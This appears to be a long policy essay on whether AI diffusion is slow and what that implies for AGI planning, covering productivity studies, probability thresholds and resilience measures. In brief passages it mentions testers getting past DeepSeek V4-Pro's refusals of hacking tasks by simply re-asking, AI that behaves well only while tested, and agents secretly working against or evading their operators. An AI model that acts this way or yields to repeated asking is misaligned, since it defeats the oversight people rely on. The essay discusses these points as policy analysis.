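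The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not game the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

It's harder to say how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its old level. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. It might have come from better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated, so the researchers put AI's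 contribution somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and two stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

The gains also varied widely. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was only 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Factory owners likewise gained most from electricity when they could build new factories. Old code may be harder for AI because it depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, though the newer codebases also used more modern programming languages and tools.

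The company then ran short of reviewers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. In response, the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

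The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence against slow damage, because code can work well today and still be so badly organised that the next change takes twice as long. Poor organisation would not show up in a count of reversals for years.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether the extra code becomes software that people use. Their sample included more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a control group from the week of adoption might have included people who were already using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

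The gains shrink at every step towards a finished product. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and put out only 1.3 times as many releases (versions packaged for others to use).

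Pull requests sit near the middle of the chain, so the company that merged twice as many may be delivering far less than twice as much to its customers.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to bottlenecks, and they estimate how easily AI's output can replace the human effort that comes after it. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ, and it determines ρ in the earlier production formula through ρ = 1 − 1/σ. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. With equal weights for AI and human work in that simple formula, even unlimited AI could then raise output by only 26%. The researchers' own model links several stages, so 26% isn't their forecast, but it illustrates how tightly human work would limit the gains if the estimate stayed the same.

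It may well change, however. The estimate describes a period in which people did most of the reviewing and decided what to release. The company in He and colleagues' study also had a human bottleneck, but automated much of it within months. Anyone who assumed in mid-2025 that the firm's bottleneck would last would have been wrong by the following spring. Whether the firm was wise to do this depends on defects that may not have surfaced yet.

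A further obstacle is getting customers to use new products. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store. But the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, people may need time to discover them, or people may already have enough apps. In that last case, cheaper production would add little however well AI spread, and the flat usage would be weak evidence of slow diffusion. The data leave out software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

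### The national figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 alone was an annual rate of 3.6% (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). In December the bureau raised that estimate to 4.9% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026*, 2026). If the figures for the other quarters are unchanged, the revision raises the yearly increase to about 2.4%.

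A rate of 4.9% sustained for a decade would be extraordinary, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and the figure for this one changed by more than a third in a month. Productivity figures also don't separate AI from other causes of growth, such as firms buying better machines or the least productive businesses closing. In manufacturing, output per hour fell at an annual rate of 0.5% in the same quarter.

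Even a large effect on programmers would be hard to see in these numbers. If programmers account for 2% of a country's labour costs and AI lets them deliver 30% more finished software, the direct gain to the economy is about 0.6%, or 0.15% a year if it arrives over four years. The December revision alone changed the estimated level of output per hour by about 0.3%. So these statistics can't prove that AI does little when productivity growth is ordinary, or that it does a lot after one good quarter.

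The jobs data supported the normal technology view better, at least until the spring. In May 2026, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount, Derek Thompson accepted their argument about work because growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI showed rising employment and wages. The rise in those jobs is the strongest evidence of the three, but the average for an occupation can rise while its youngest workers struggle. If a law firm raises its senior lawyers' pay and stops hiring graduates, the profession's average wage goes up. To detect this, researchers need to compare young and older workers in the same firm and rule out other reasons for a hiring freeze, such as high interest rates.

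Researchers usually decide which jobs are vulnerable by rating whether a language model could in theory speed up each of a job's tasks. Researchers at Anthropic compared such ratings with what people actually ask its model Claude to do. Of the tasks they observed, 97% fell into categories rated as feasible, so the ratings are a good guide to where people use AI. But people hardly use Claude for many of the other feasible tasks. For example, authorising a drug refill and informing the pharmacy is rated as fully exposed, but the researchers never saw Claude do it. They suggest that the law, the need for particular software and the need for human checks can delay such uses. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same mechanism, although a missing task doesn't by itself show which obstacle is responsible.

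### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's two test predictions are that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions have little to do with productivity, and the results above don't test them, because a model that proves theorems or designs bathrooms could still fail at both tasks.

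The exact wording of the predictions determines what would refute them. In a fair forecasting contest, the model and a trained team would answer the same questions on the same day, about events that hadn't happened yet. One common score is the squared error, which gives 0.09 to a forecaster who put 70% on an event that then occurs and 0.01 to one who put 90% on it. The lowest average over many questions wins. A model that beats only casual forecasters, or beats a trained team by a tiny margin, hasn't refuted the prediction.

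On persuasion, the tester would have to show that a chatbot gets people to make a sacrifice, such as giving up money they could have kept, more often than a skilled human persuader does. Changing people's opinions about a tax would not be enough. The word "meaningfully" is a weakness in the forecasting prediction because it leaves open how large a lead would count. Naming a margin before the next contest could fix this.

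### Which forecast the evidence favours

| Finding | Better fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commits up 180%, releases up 30% | Slow diffusion | Human work later in the chain absorbs most of the gain |
| Little gain in the company's older code | Slow diffusion | Existing systems are harder to change than new ones |
| AI reviews rise from 19% to 84% of pull requests | Fast diffusion | The firm automated its own bottleneck within months |
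| Remote Labor Index rises from 2.5% to 41.3% | Fast diffusion | Open-ended work that clients pay for improved about as quickly as exam scores |
| One firm doubles its pull requests in ten months | Both | The delay is real, but far shorter than decades |
| Ordinary yearly productivity growth, one strong quarter | Both | Each side expects modest totals at this stage |

The evidence supports the normal technology view's mechanism better than its timing. Gains stalled at the stages of work done by people and depended on reorganisation, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But the clearest case of reorganisation took less than a year, whereas factories took forty years to reorganise around electricity. He and colleagues chose a company with unlimited AI budgets, a determined boss and plenty of new code, and they regard its results as an upper bound. Most firms will be slower, but they would have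 to be about 24 times slower to take two decades.

The pull requests and freelance floor plans in these studies do not need a regulator's approval, and a bad one rarely hurts anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors are dangerous, as in medicine, and where the law requires a person to decide. Ten months at a software company is therefore very weak evidence about a hospital or a benefits office. The findings count against a forecast that AI adoption in software will take decades, but they barely affect the same forecast for public services.

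## Does slow diffusion make planning for imminent AGI a policy error?

A forecast of slow diffusion doesn't tell a government what to do. A minister could accept that hospitals and benefits offices will need decades to absorb AI and still want a plan for AGI arriving in 2028, just as a minister can expect a mild winter and still stock road salt. Narayanan and Kapoor need several more steps to get from their forecast to their advice. They don't number the steps, but across their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and *AGI is not a milestone*, the argument runs roughly like this:

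1. AI has its large effects, good and bad, when people use it, more than when a laboratory builds it.
2. Use spreads through society over decades.
3. A lead of a few months in building the best model is therefore worth little.
4. Emergency measures for imminent AGI, such as bans, licences and crash programmes, carry large costs.
5. Governments should therefore not adopt them.

Some governments that expect AGI soon would race to build it first, and others would restrict who may build it. The claim about leads counts against racing, and the claim about costs counts mostly against restriction.

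### From diffusion to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from use because a machine has to prove reliable before people give it access to anything important. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take the order literally and steal them. Its owner would then switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This reasoning applies to machines that misunderstand instructions, but less well to a machine that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Misuse by attackers and AI research inside a laboratory also require hardly any diffusion.

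The claim that AI will take decades to diffuse is about society as a whole, so it could be true even if AI spread quickly in the uses that worry a government. If 95 out of 100 industries take thirty years to adopt AI and the other five take two, diffusion takes decades on average, but officials responsible for those five have only two years to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were fast enough. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation.

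*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI will resemble past technologies because its effects will be gradual. The objection is fair, since a change could take forty years and still end with machines running most of the economy. But the reply also says their policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because if AI is abnormal, the West has even more reason not to slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

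The claim about leads does follow if every country needs decades to put AI to use. Suppose the share of firms making full use of AI rises along an S-shaped curve and takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90%. A country that starts six months before an equally fast rival is never more than about two percentage points ahead. But if the rival needs only 20 years, it overtakes the leader within 18 months. When half of the leader's firms make full use of AI, 73% of the rival's do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread innovations and that this capacity has a major effect on their power.

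This arithmetic assumes that the lead stays at six months. If the leader's AI made its research ten times faster, those six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace. A lead could also matter if the leader used it to stop everyone else. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes the belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage, and thinks a strategy based on this incomplete picture could do more harm than the threat itself. The atomic bomb is one case in which a lead brought no permanent advantage. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own, though a leader with different aims might have used the lead differently.

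Beall (2025) testified to the US House of Representatives that America is in two races with China. One is a familiar competition for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge, and the other is a race towards superintelligence. The S-shaped diffusion curve applies to the economic part of the first race, but it applies to the second only if superintelligence would also need decades to have its effects, which is the point in dispute.

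Emergency measures can do serious harm. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warns that leaders who expect a contest for superintelligence to end within a few years could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. Kannegieter cites the red scares and the domino theory, which led the United States to support coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the concentration that restrictions could cause. When many products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. Restrictions would also leave only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs.

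Even so, large costs rule out a measure only if they exceed the losses it would prevent. The five steps do not estimate the losses that emergency measures would prevent if AGI arrived soon.

### What a dash for AGI could displace

Racing to AGI also diverts effort from adopting existing AI, which is the main concern of the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, their 2025 article for Foreign Affairs, urges Washington to treat competition with China as a marathon. China's AI Plus initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. China invests in AGI too, but they think its emphasis is clearly on using the AI it already has or will soon have. For the United States, they cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reach production.

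They would spend public money on training officials to use AI, replacing outdated government computer and data systems, and giving university researchers access to computing power. Otherwise, they warn, America could keep producing "the world's fanciest models" and still fall behind countries that use AI better. Their historical example is the modern combustion engine, which the German engineer Nicolaus Otto invented in 1876. The leading early carmaker was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production rather than better engines. German carmakers also did well eventually. The example supports the claim that a lead in invention matters little in a market, where coming second can still be very profitable.

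Opportunity cost matters only where two aims compete for the same resources. A ministry with forty AI engineers, for example, has fewer to modernise the tax system if some are studying the newest models. Horowitz and Kahn give few examples of such a conflict. Most of their evidence that Washington is fixated on AGI consists of hearings, reports and proposals, including a bill to make the Pentagon set up an AGI steering committee, which would cost very little. They also acknowledge that officials shouldn't stop thinking about AGI, and that some of the best policies, such as investment in chips and the power supply, serve both aims. Their argument is therefore good against a crash programme that takes money from adoption, but it hardly applies to cheaper kinds of planning.

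In September 2025 they also gave technical reasons to doubt that superintelligence was near, including AI models' shallow reasoning and lack of long-term memory. Better models could remove those reasons, but they wouldn't affect the historical argument based on Otto's engine.

### Other routes to the same verdict

Kannegieter's article relies much more heavily on technical obstacles. Kannegieter was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted AGI by 2027, and argued in August 2024 that language models couldn't reason. The best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, and GPT-4 got no more than 10% of its calculations right once the numbers reached five digits. Two years later AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. A government that had put off planning because models couldn't reason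 would have lost its grounds for waiting. Kannegieter's point that much expertise is tacit, which Narayanan and Kapoor also make, has held up better.

Opponents of AGI planning also cited a survey of 475 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This finding does not establish what the title says, because a researcher who doubted that scaling would be enough could still have expected somebody to find a better method by 2028.

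Narayanan and Kapoor write that the diffusion argument holds even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". Rapid adoption would count against it, as would AI that removed the slow steps in adoption. But if no test score can show that the argument has stopped holding, governments have to rely on adoption data, which arrive after the change has begun.

Other critics object that nobody can plan for something undefined. Salvaggio discusses a 2025 interview about AGI between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. They first define AGI as doing anything a person can do behind a computer, "but better", and by the end as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that the later definition could describe a calculator. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) finds definitions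 ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which Salvaggio co-wrote, describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people all use the term "AGI" and assume they share a goal. The paper also warns of "generality debt", the practice of putting off hard decisions in the hope that a general tool will settle them later. Salvaggio's example is using ever more energy now because AGI may one day explain how to stop climate change.

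Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address researchers choosing what to build, and their argument is weaker when applied to governments deciding what to guard against. They acknowledge that contested concepts aren't inherently a problem, and give privacy as an example. Legislatures pass privacy laws without agreeing on what privacy is, by writing specific rules. A plan for AGI could likewise name a measurable trigger, such as AI carrying out a certain share of a laboratory's research without help. The lack of a definition is therefore a good reason to reject a law that takes effect "when AGI arrives", but not to go without a plan.

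AI Now mainly objects that talk of AGI serves the companies that sell AI. It says such talk attracts investment, excuses the costs of data centres and lets governments put off dealing with the harm that present systems do. As a warning, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars seeking general advances in AI. The programme failed even by its own standards. AI Now says the programme relied, as AI companies do now, on scaling up computing power and data. But scaling has since produced much of the progress the programme sought, which weakens the comparison. A company's financial interest in a forecast is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false.

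### Preparing for an unlikely disaster

Governments prepare for many things that they don't expect to happen. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that national security leaders rarely choose their problems. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upended Joe Biden's hope for "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. They conclude that Washington should prepare for disruption from AI, possibly including AGI, "whether one is bullish or bearish" about the technology, because events could force it to act this decade.

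Chorev and Predd's examples are all surprises that happened. A fair test would also count the disasters that governments prepared for but that never happened, because those show what needless preparation wastes.

A simple calculation brings the two sides of that test together. Let *p* be the probability that AGI is imminent, *B* the net benefit of a measure if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure if it isn't. The expected gain from acting is

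*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), provided that *B* and *C* are positive. If *C* is 1 and *B* is 9, the threshold is 10%. A minister who puts the chance of imminent AGI at 15% expects to gain 0.5 by acting, and one who puts it at 5% expects to lose 0.5.

Neither minister thinks imminent AGI is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor present slow change as the median outcome, which leaves about half of the probability for faster change. So even if their forecast is correct, a measure with a 10% threshold could still be worth taking. It wouldn't become a mistake if AGI then failed to arrive, just as insuring a house isn't a mistake if the house doesn't burn down.

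The threshold depends heavily on the measure, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | *C* | *B* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contingency plan and a small trained staff | 0.05 | 2 | 2.4% |
| A licensing system that works | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A crash programme | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| A restriction that makes imminent AGI more dangerous | 1 | −2 | Never |

Chorev and Predd's argument is convincing for the first row, where even a sceptic might accept the odds. It doesn't justify a crash programme unless they also show that AGI is fairly likely to arrive soon or that the programme would be cheap.

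A government can also wait for a warning. Suppose a clear sign of AGI would appear in time in two cases out of three, and acting then would work as well as acting now. Acting now would make a difference only in the remaining third, so the benefit of not waiting would fall from 9 to 3 and the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. Early-warning systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, therefore weaken the case for emergency measures, but only if someone with the authority to act sees the sign. That may be difficult if the sign first appears inside a company.

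In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) also want Washington to stop looking for the right prediction. They set out eight possible worlds and look for choices that would protect America's advantage in several of them. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they advise policymakers to choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous ones. Under this method, a government could adopt the normal technology view as its base case and still take some precautions in case it is wrong.

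### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation because they don't think anyone can estimate *p* reliably. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and again in 2025, they argue that a probability needs a basis in data or a model. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they report personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

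Narayanan and Kapoor also separate risks that research could settle from risks that it couldn't. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how events might unfold, so research couldn't resolve it in the same way. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent, is like the asteroid. Research might show that the true risk is zero, so they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal. But measurements can also show that an asteroid will hit, in which case earlier preparation would be valuable.

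They are right that nobody can prove the probability is 10% to someone who believes it is 1%. But a government still has to decide, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if *p* is below the threshold. It may not need a precise figure. If informed estimates run from 1% to 40%, everyone should support a measure with a threshold of 0.5% and oppose one with a threshold of 60%. The disagreement matters only for measures with thresholds in between, though these probably include most of the controversial ones.

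An example in the 2024 essay works against its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Governments ignore this danger because they judge it extremely unlikely, though they have no record of past invasions and no precise model of future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of ungrounded judgment shouldn't guide policy, but calling slow change the "median outcome" is also a judgment about probability. They could reply that they base their forecast on similar cases, namely earlier general-purpose technologies, but the two sides disagree about whether AI is comparable to those technologies.

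Their critique also applies better to forecasts of extinction than to forecasts of AGI's arrival. Nobody has data on human extinction by AI, but researchers can measure how much paid work AI completes and how quickly firms adopt it. These trends don't yield a reliable date for AGI, but they can move a reasonable person's estimate up or down.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but promotes tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability. One textbook method of this general kind is minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. With *C* at 1 and *B* at 9, the government could lose 1 by acting and 9 by failing to act, so it should act. Because the method ignores *p*, a government following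 it would also have to build a defence against aliens whenever the defence cost less than the damage from an invasion, so some judgment of likelihood is still needed.

So the critique holds against a government that justifies a drastic law with a single figure for *p*, but it doesn't show that governments shouldn't prepare for unlikely disasters.

### Restrictions that backfire

A stronger reply is that *B* may be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle, because a country that relies on keeping powerful AI in a few hands tends to neglect its other defences. If someone steals a model or a hostile state trains its own, the country is unprepared.

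Suppose a restriction brings a benefit of 9 if it holds and a loss of 6 if it fails. If *q* is the chance that it fails, then

*B* = 9(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 9 − 15*q*.

With a 40% chance of failure, *B* falls to 3 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. If the chance of failure is above 60%, *B* is negative, and the restriction does harm even if AGI is certainly imminent. Narayanan and Kapoor think failure is likely, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling and criminals can ignore licences. Someone who thinks that controls on chips or laboratories would hold for a few critical years would choose a lower *q* and reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula.

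Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict between control and distribution. Restricting the most advanced models to governments or trusted parties might prevent one disaster but make another, the concentration of power, more likely. The writer doubts that either extreme would end well.

Distributing AI widely can also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Promoting open-weight models, which they support, doesn't pass this test, because they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They sensibly recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

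The comparison also depends on what a government would do instead. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build resilience, but in their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. They attribute this partly to a slow and rigid American federal government, and partly to the fact that it is easier to justify imposing measures on AI companies than on society at large. A restriction that looks worse than a well-funded resilience programme may still look better than an unfunded one. The argument that restrictions backfire therefore applies to measures that are easy to evade, in a country that would otherwise strengthen its defences, but not to planning that restricts nobody.

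### Limits on liberty

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that some of a policy's downsides don't belong in a calculation at all. They distinguish between requiring a licence to develop a model and paying for defences against AI, because only the licence restricts what people may do. They hold that a licence requirement needs reasons that reasonable people can't reject. They saw this principle in the dispute over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but many scholars and advocates of progress thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. The reasons for the bill hadn't convinced people who didn't share its unstated premises.

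The principle is a serious obstacle to compulsory measures justified only by a disputed forecast of AGI. It becomes less of an obstacle as evidence accumulates, since a prediction is easier to reasonably reject than a documented series of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the principle only to protect companies from the state, and don't explain what would protect other people from the companies. People who live near a chemical plant can reasonably object to the owner running it as he likes without first proving that it will explode. Someone who fears AGI could object in the same way to a company's freedom to build it.

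The principle doesn't apply to most preparation, because training officials, funding research and writing contingency plans limit nobody's freedom except through the taxes that pay for them.

### The military gap

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow diffusion to policy has a gap because it leaves out military AI. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power. The harm from an accident falls mainly on the country that was careless, so countries have little reason to race each other into danger, and none did over nuclear power. They accept that there was an arms race over nuclear weapons and that military AI is a real concern. But much of the planning for AGI starts from military competition, which the comparison with nuclear power doesn't cover. The S-shaped diffusion curve describes civilian firms, so it doesn't rebut the argument, quoted in Lawfare, that military AI will be a race in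 which "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

Several of the factors that slow civilian diffusion are weaker in an army. Soldiers can't switch to a competitor if they dislike a product, commanders can order its use, and a government at war accepts errors that no medical regulator would allow. But armies are large bureaucracies. Horowitz and Kahn report that American national security agencies lag in hardware, computing power and data management after decades of departments keeping their systems separate, and they expect the Pentagon will need billions of dollars for procurement. An army might take as long as a hospital to reorganise its logistics around AI, but a cyber unit of fifty people could start using a new model within a week.

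A lead of a few months could then matter a lot if a war began during those months and only a small unit was needed to use the new capability. How likely this is depends on how long armed forces take to put a new model to use in combat. Outsiders can't measure that well because most of the records are secret. A defence ministry could check its own files for when a model became available, when a unit received it and when that unit could do something new with it.

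## Which government measures would this view drop, keep or add?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most measures that limit who can have powerful AI, and want governments to spend much more on coping with AI that anyone might have. The table applies their view to the main measures under discussion. "Keep" means that a government should retain the measure after giving up its plans for imminent AGI, even if much of the measure is still only a proposal, as in Washington.

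| Measure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Drop | Better models don't remove the obstacles to using them |
| Licences to build models | Drop | Criminals ignore them, and they leave fewer companies in the market |
| Bans on open-weight models | Drop | Defenders and researchers lose tools that attackers can still get |
| Export controls on AI chips | Mixed | The restriction is modest, but so is the delay it causes |
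| Voluntary testing before release | Accept | It can give defenders time to prepare |
| Transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Keep | They produce evidence about any kind of AI |
| Safe harbours for researchers, expertise in government, early warning | Keep | They help a government notice that its forecast is wrong |
| Defences for hospitals, schools and power grids | Add | They work against attackers with or without AI |
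| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Add | An attacker needs materials as well as information |
| Help with adoption | Add | The benefits of AI don't arrive by themselves |
| Several regulators instead of one | Add, with caution | One regulator's mistake would affect everything |
| Limits on closed-loop AI research | Open to it | People could lose control of a process they no longer take part in |

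Most of these verdicts come from essays that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 and 2026. The verdict on closed-loop research, in which AI builds better AI with no person involved, is the least settled. It comes from a short remark Narayanan made in September 2026.

### Crash programmes, licences and bans

A "Manhattan Project" for AGI would be a state programme to build AGI first, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan call the idea misguided because the government couldn't tell when the project had succeeded or how much more money it needed, and because better models don't ease the bottlenecks in using them. A measurable goal would solve the first problem, but it wouldn't make hospitals and tax offices any readier to use the model.

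A licensing law has to state which models it covers, and a common measure is the computation used in training. Anthropic used it in June 2026 in a framework for safety tests that it wants Congress to require. According to Quartz (2026), the tests would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need an eighth of that in three years and fall outside the rule. To cover such models, the government would have to keep lowering the limit, and its rules would reach more and more ordinary companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any serious attempt at nonproliferation to escalate in this way.

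Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a nonproliferation mindset among engineers. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to draft a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud. Its developer could give it the user's search history as evidence of intent, but that would expose more private data to the model and create a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

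Biological weapons are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than phishing, against which defences have had decades to mature. They say that AI makes bioterrorism an AI risk no more than the internet makes it an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. A terrorist still has to obtain materials and equipment and needs practical skill that nobody has written down. They would therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to attempt an attack with AI's help to find the gaps. These measures are sensible, but the practical skill is a barrier only as long as AI can't teach it. If a model could coach a novice through failed experiments, screening orders would become the main safeguard.

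The dispute over open-weight models is about whether defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such models in some of its own safety research, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other advantages. For example, a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to anybody. But the developer can't monitor the copies, ban an abusive user or withdraw the model. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

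Defenders have used these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems can fend off millions more attacks. A critic named Papadatos replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Papadatos is right about most hospitals today. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments pay to make hospitals quicker. But the need for that spending is a poor reason to release dangerous models before governments have provided it.

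### What resilience consists of

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways to govern a new technology. A government can analyse risks in advance, restrict the technology as a precaution, hold companies liable for harm afterwards, or make society better at absorbing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough in advance. They think liability works better, but it is often unclear what caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Resilience still requires work in advance. For example, a hospital can't restore its records after an attack unless it already has backups.

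They sort the measures into four groups:

- **Protecting society's foundations**, such as the free press and fair labour markets, which other shocks threaten too.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Defending against particular harms**, through early warning, incident reports, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.
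- **Spreading AI and the authority over it**, through competition, open-weight releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators.

Incident reporting, like many of these measures, is useful under any forecast. The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it contains the failures that journalists found interesting. Researchers know very little about how criminals use AI. If companies had to report serious failures, a government that expects slow change would learn which products to regulate, and one that expects AGI soon would learn whether AI agents had begun to evade their operators.

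Narayanan and Kapoor think only spreading AI could backfire if superintelligence turned out to be possible. Officials know where to switch off a dangerous system that runs in one company's data centre, but not one that thousands of organisations have copies of, and several competing regulators might not agree to act in time. The measures in this group also differ in how easily a government can undo them, since Parliament can merge two regulators but can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. A cautious government could therefore start with competition policy and several regulators, and leave the most capable open-weight releases until last.

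Even the group of measures that supposedly do no harm carries some risk. It includes helping defenders adopt AI, but an AI agent that protects a power grid needs deep access to the grid's computers. If the agent were secretly working against its operators, it would already have the access it needed to do damage. Operators can manage this risk by limiting the agent's permissions, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for all AI, but a government can't treat the measure as harmless under every forecast.

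### Helping people use AI

If adoption is the slow step, a government that wants AI's benefits has to speed up adoption directly. Narayanan and Kapoor want public money for what they call the complements of automation, which become more valuable as machines do more. Their examples are worker training, open government data and a more reliable power grid. Private firms tend to underinvest in these because everybody benefits from them, including competitors.

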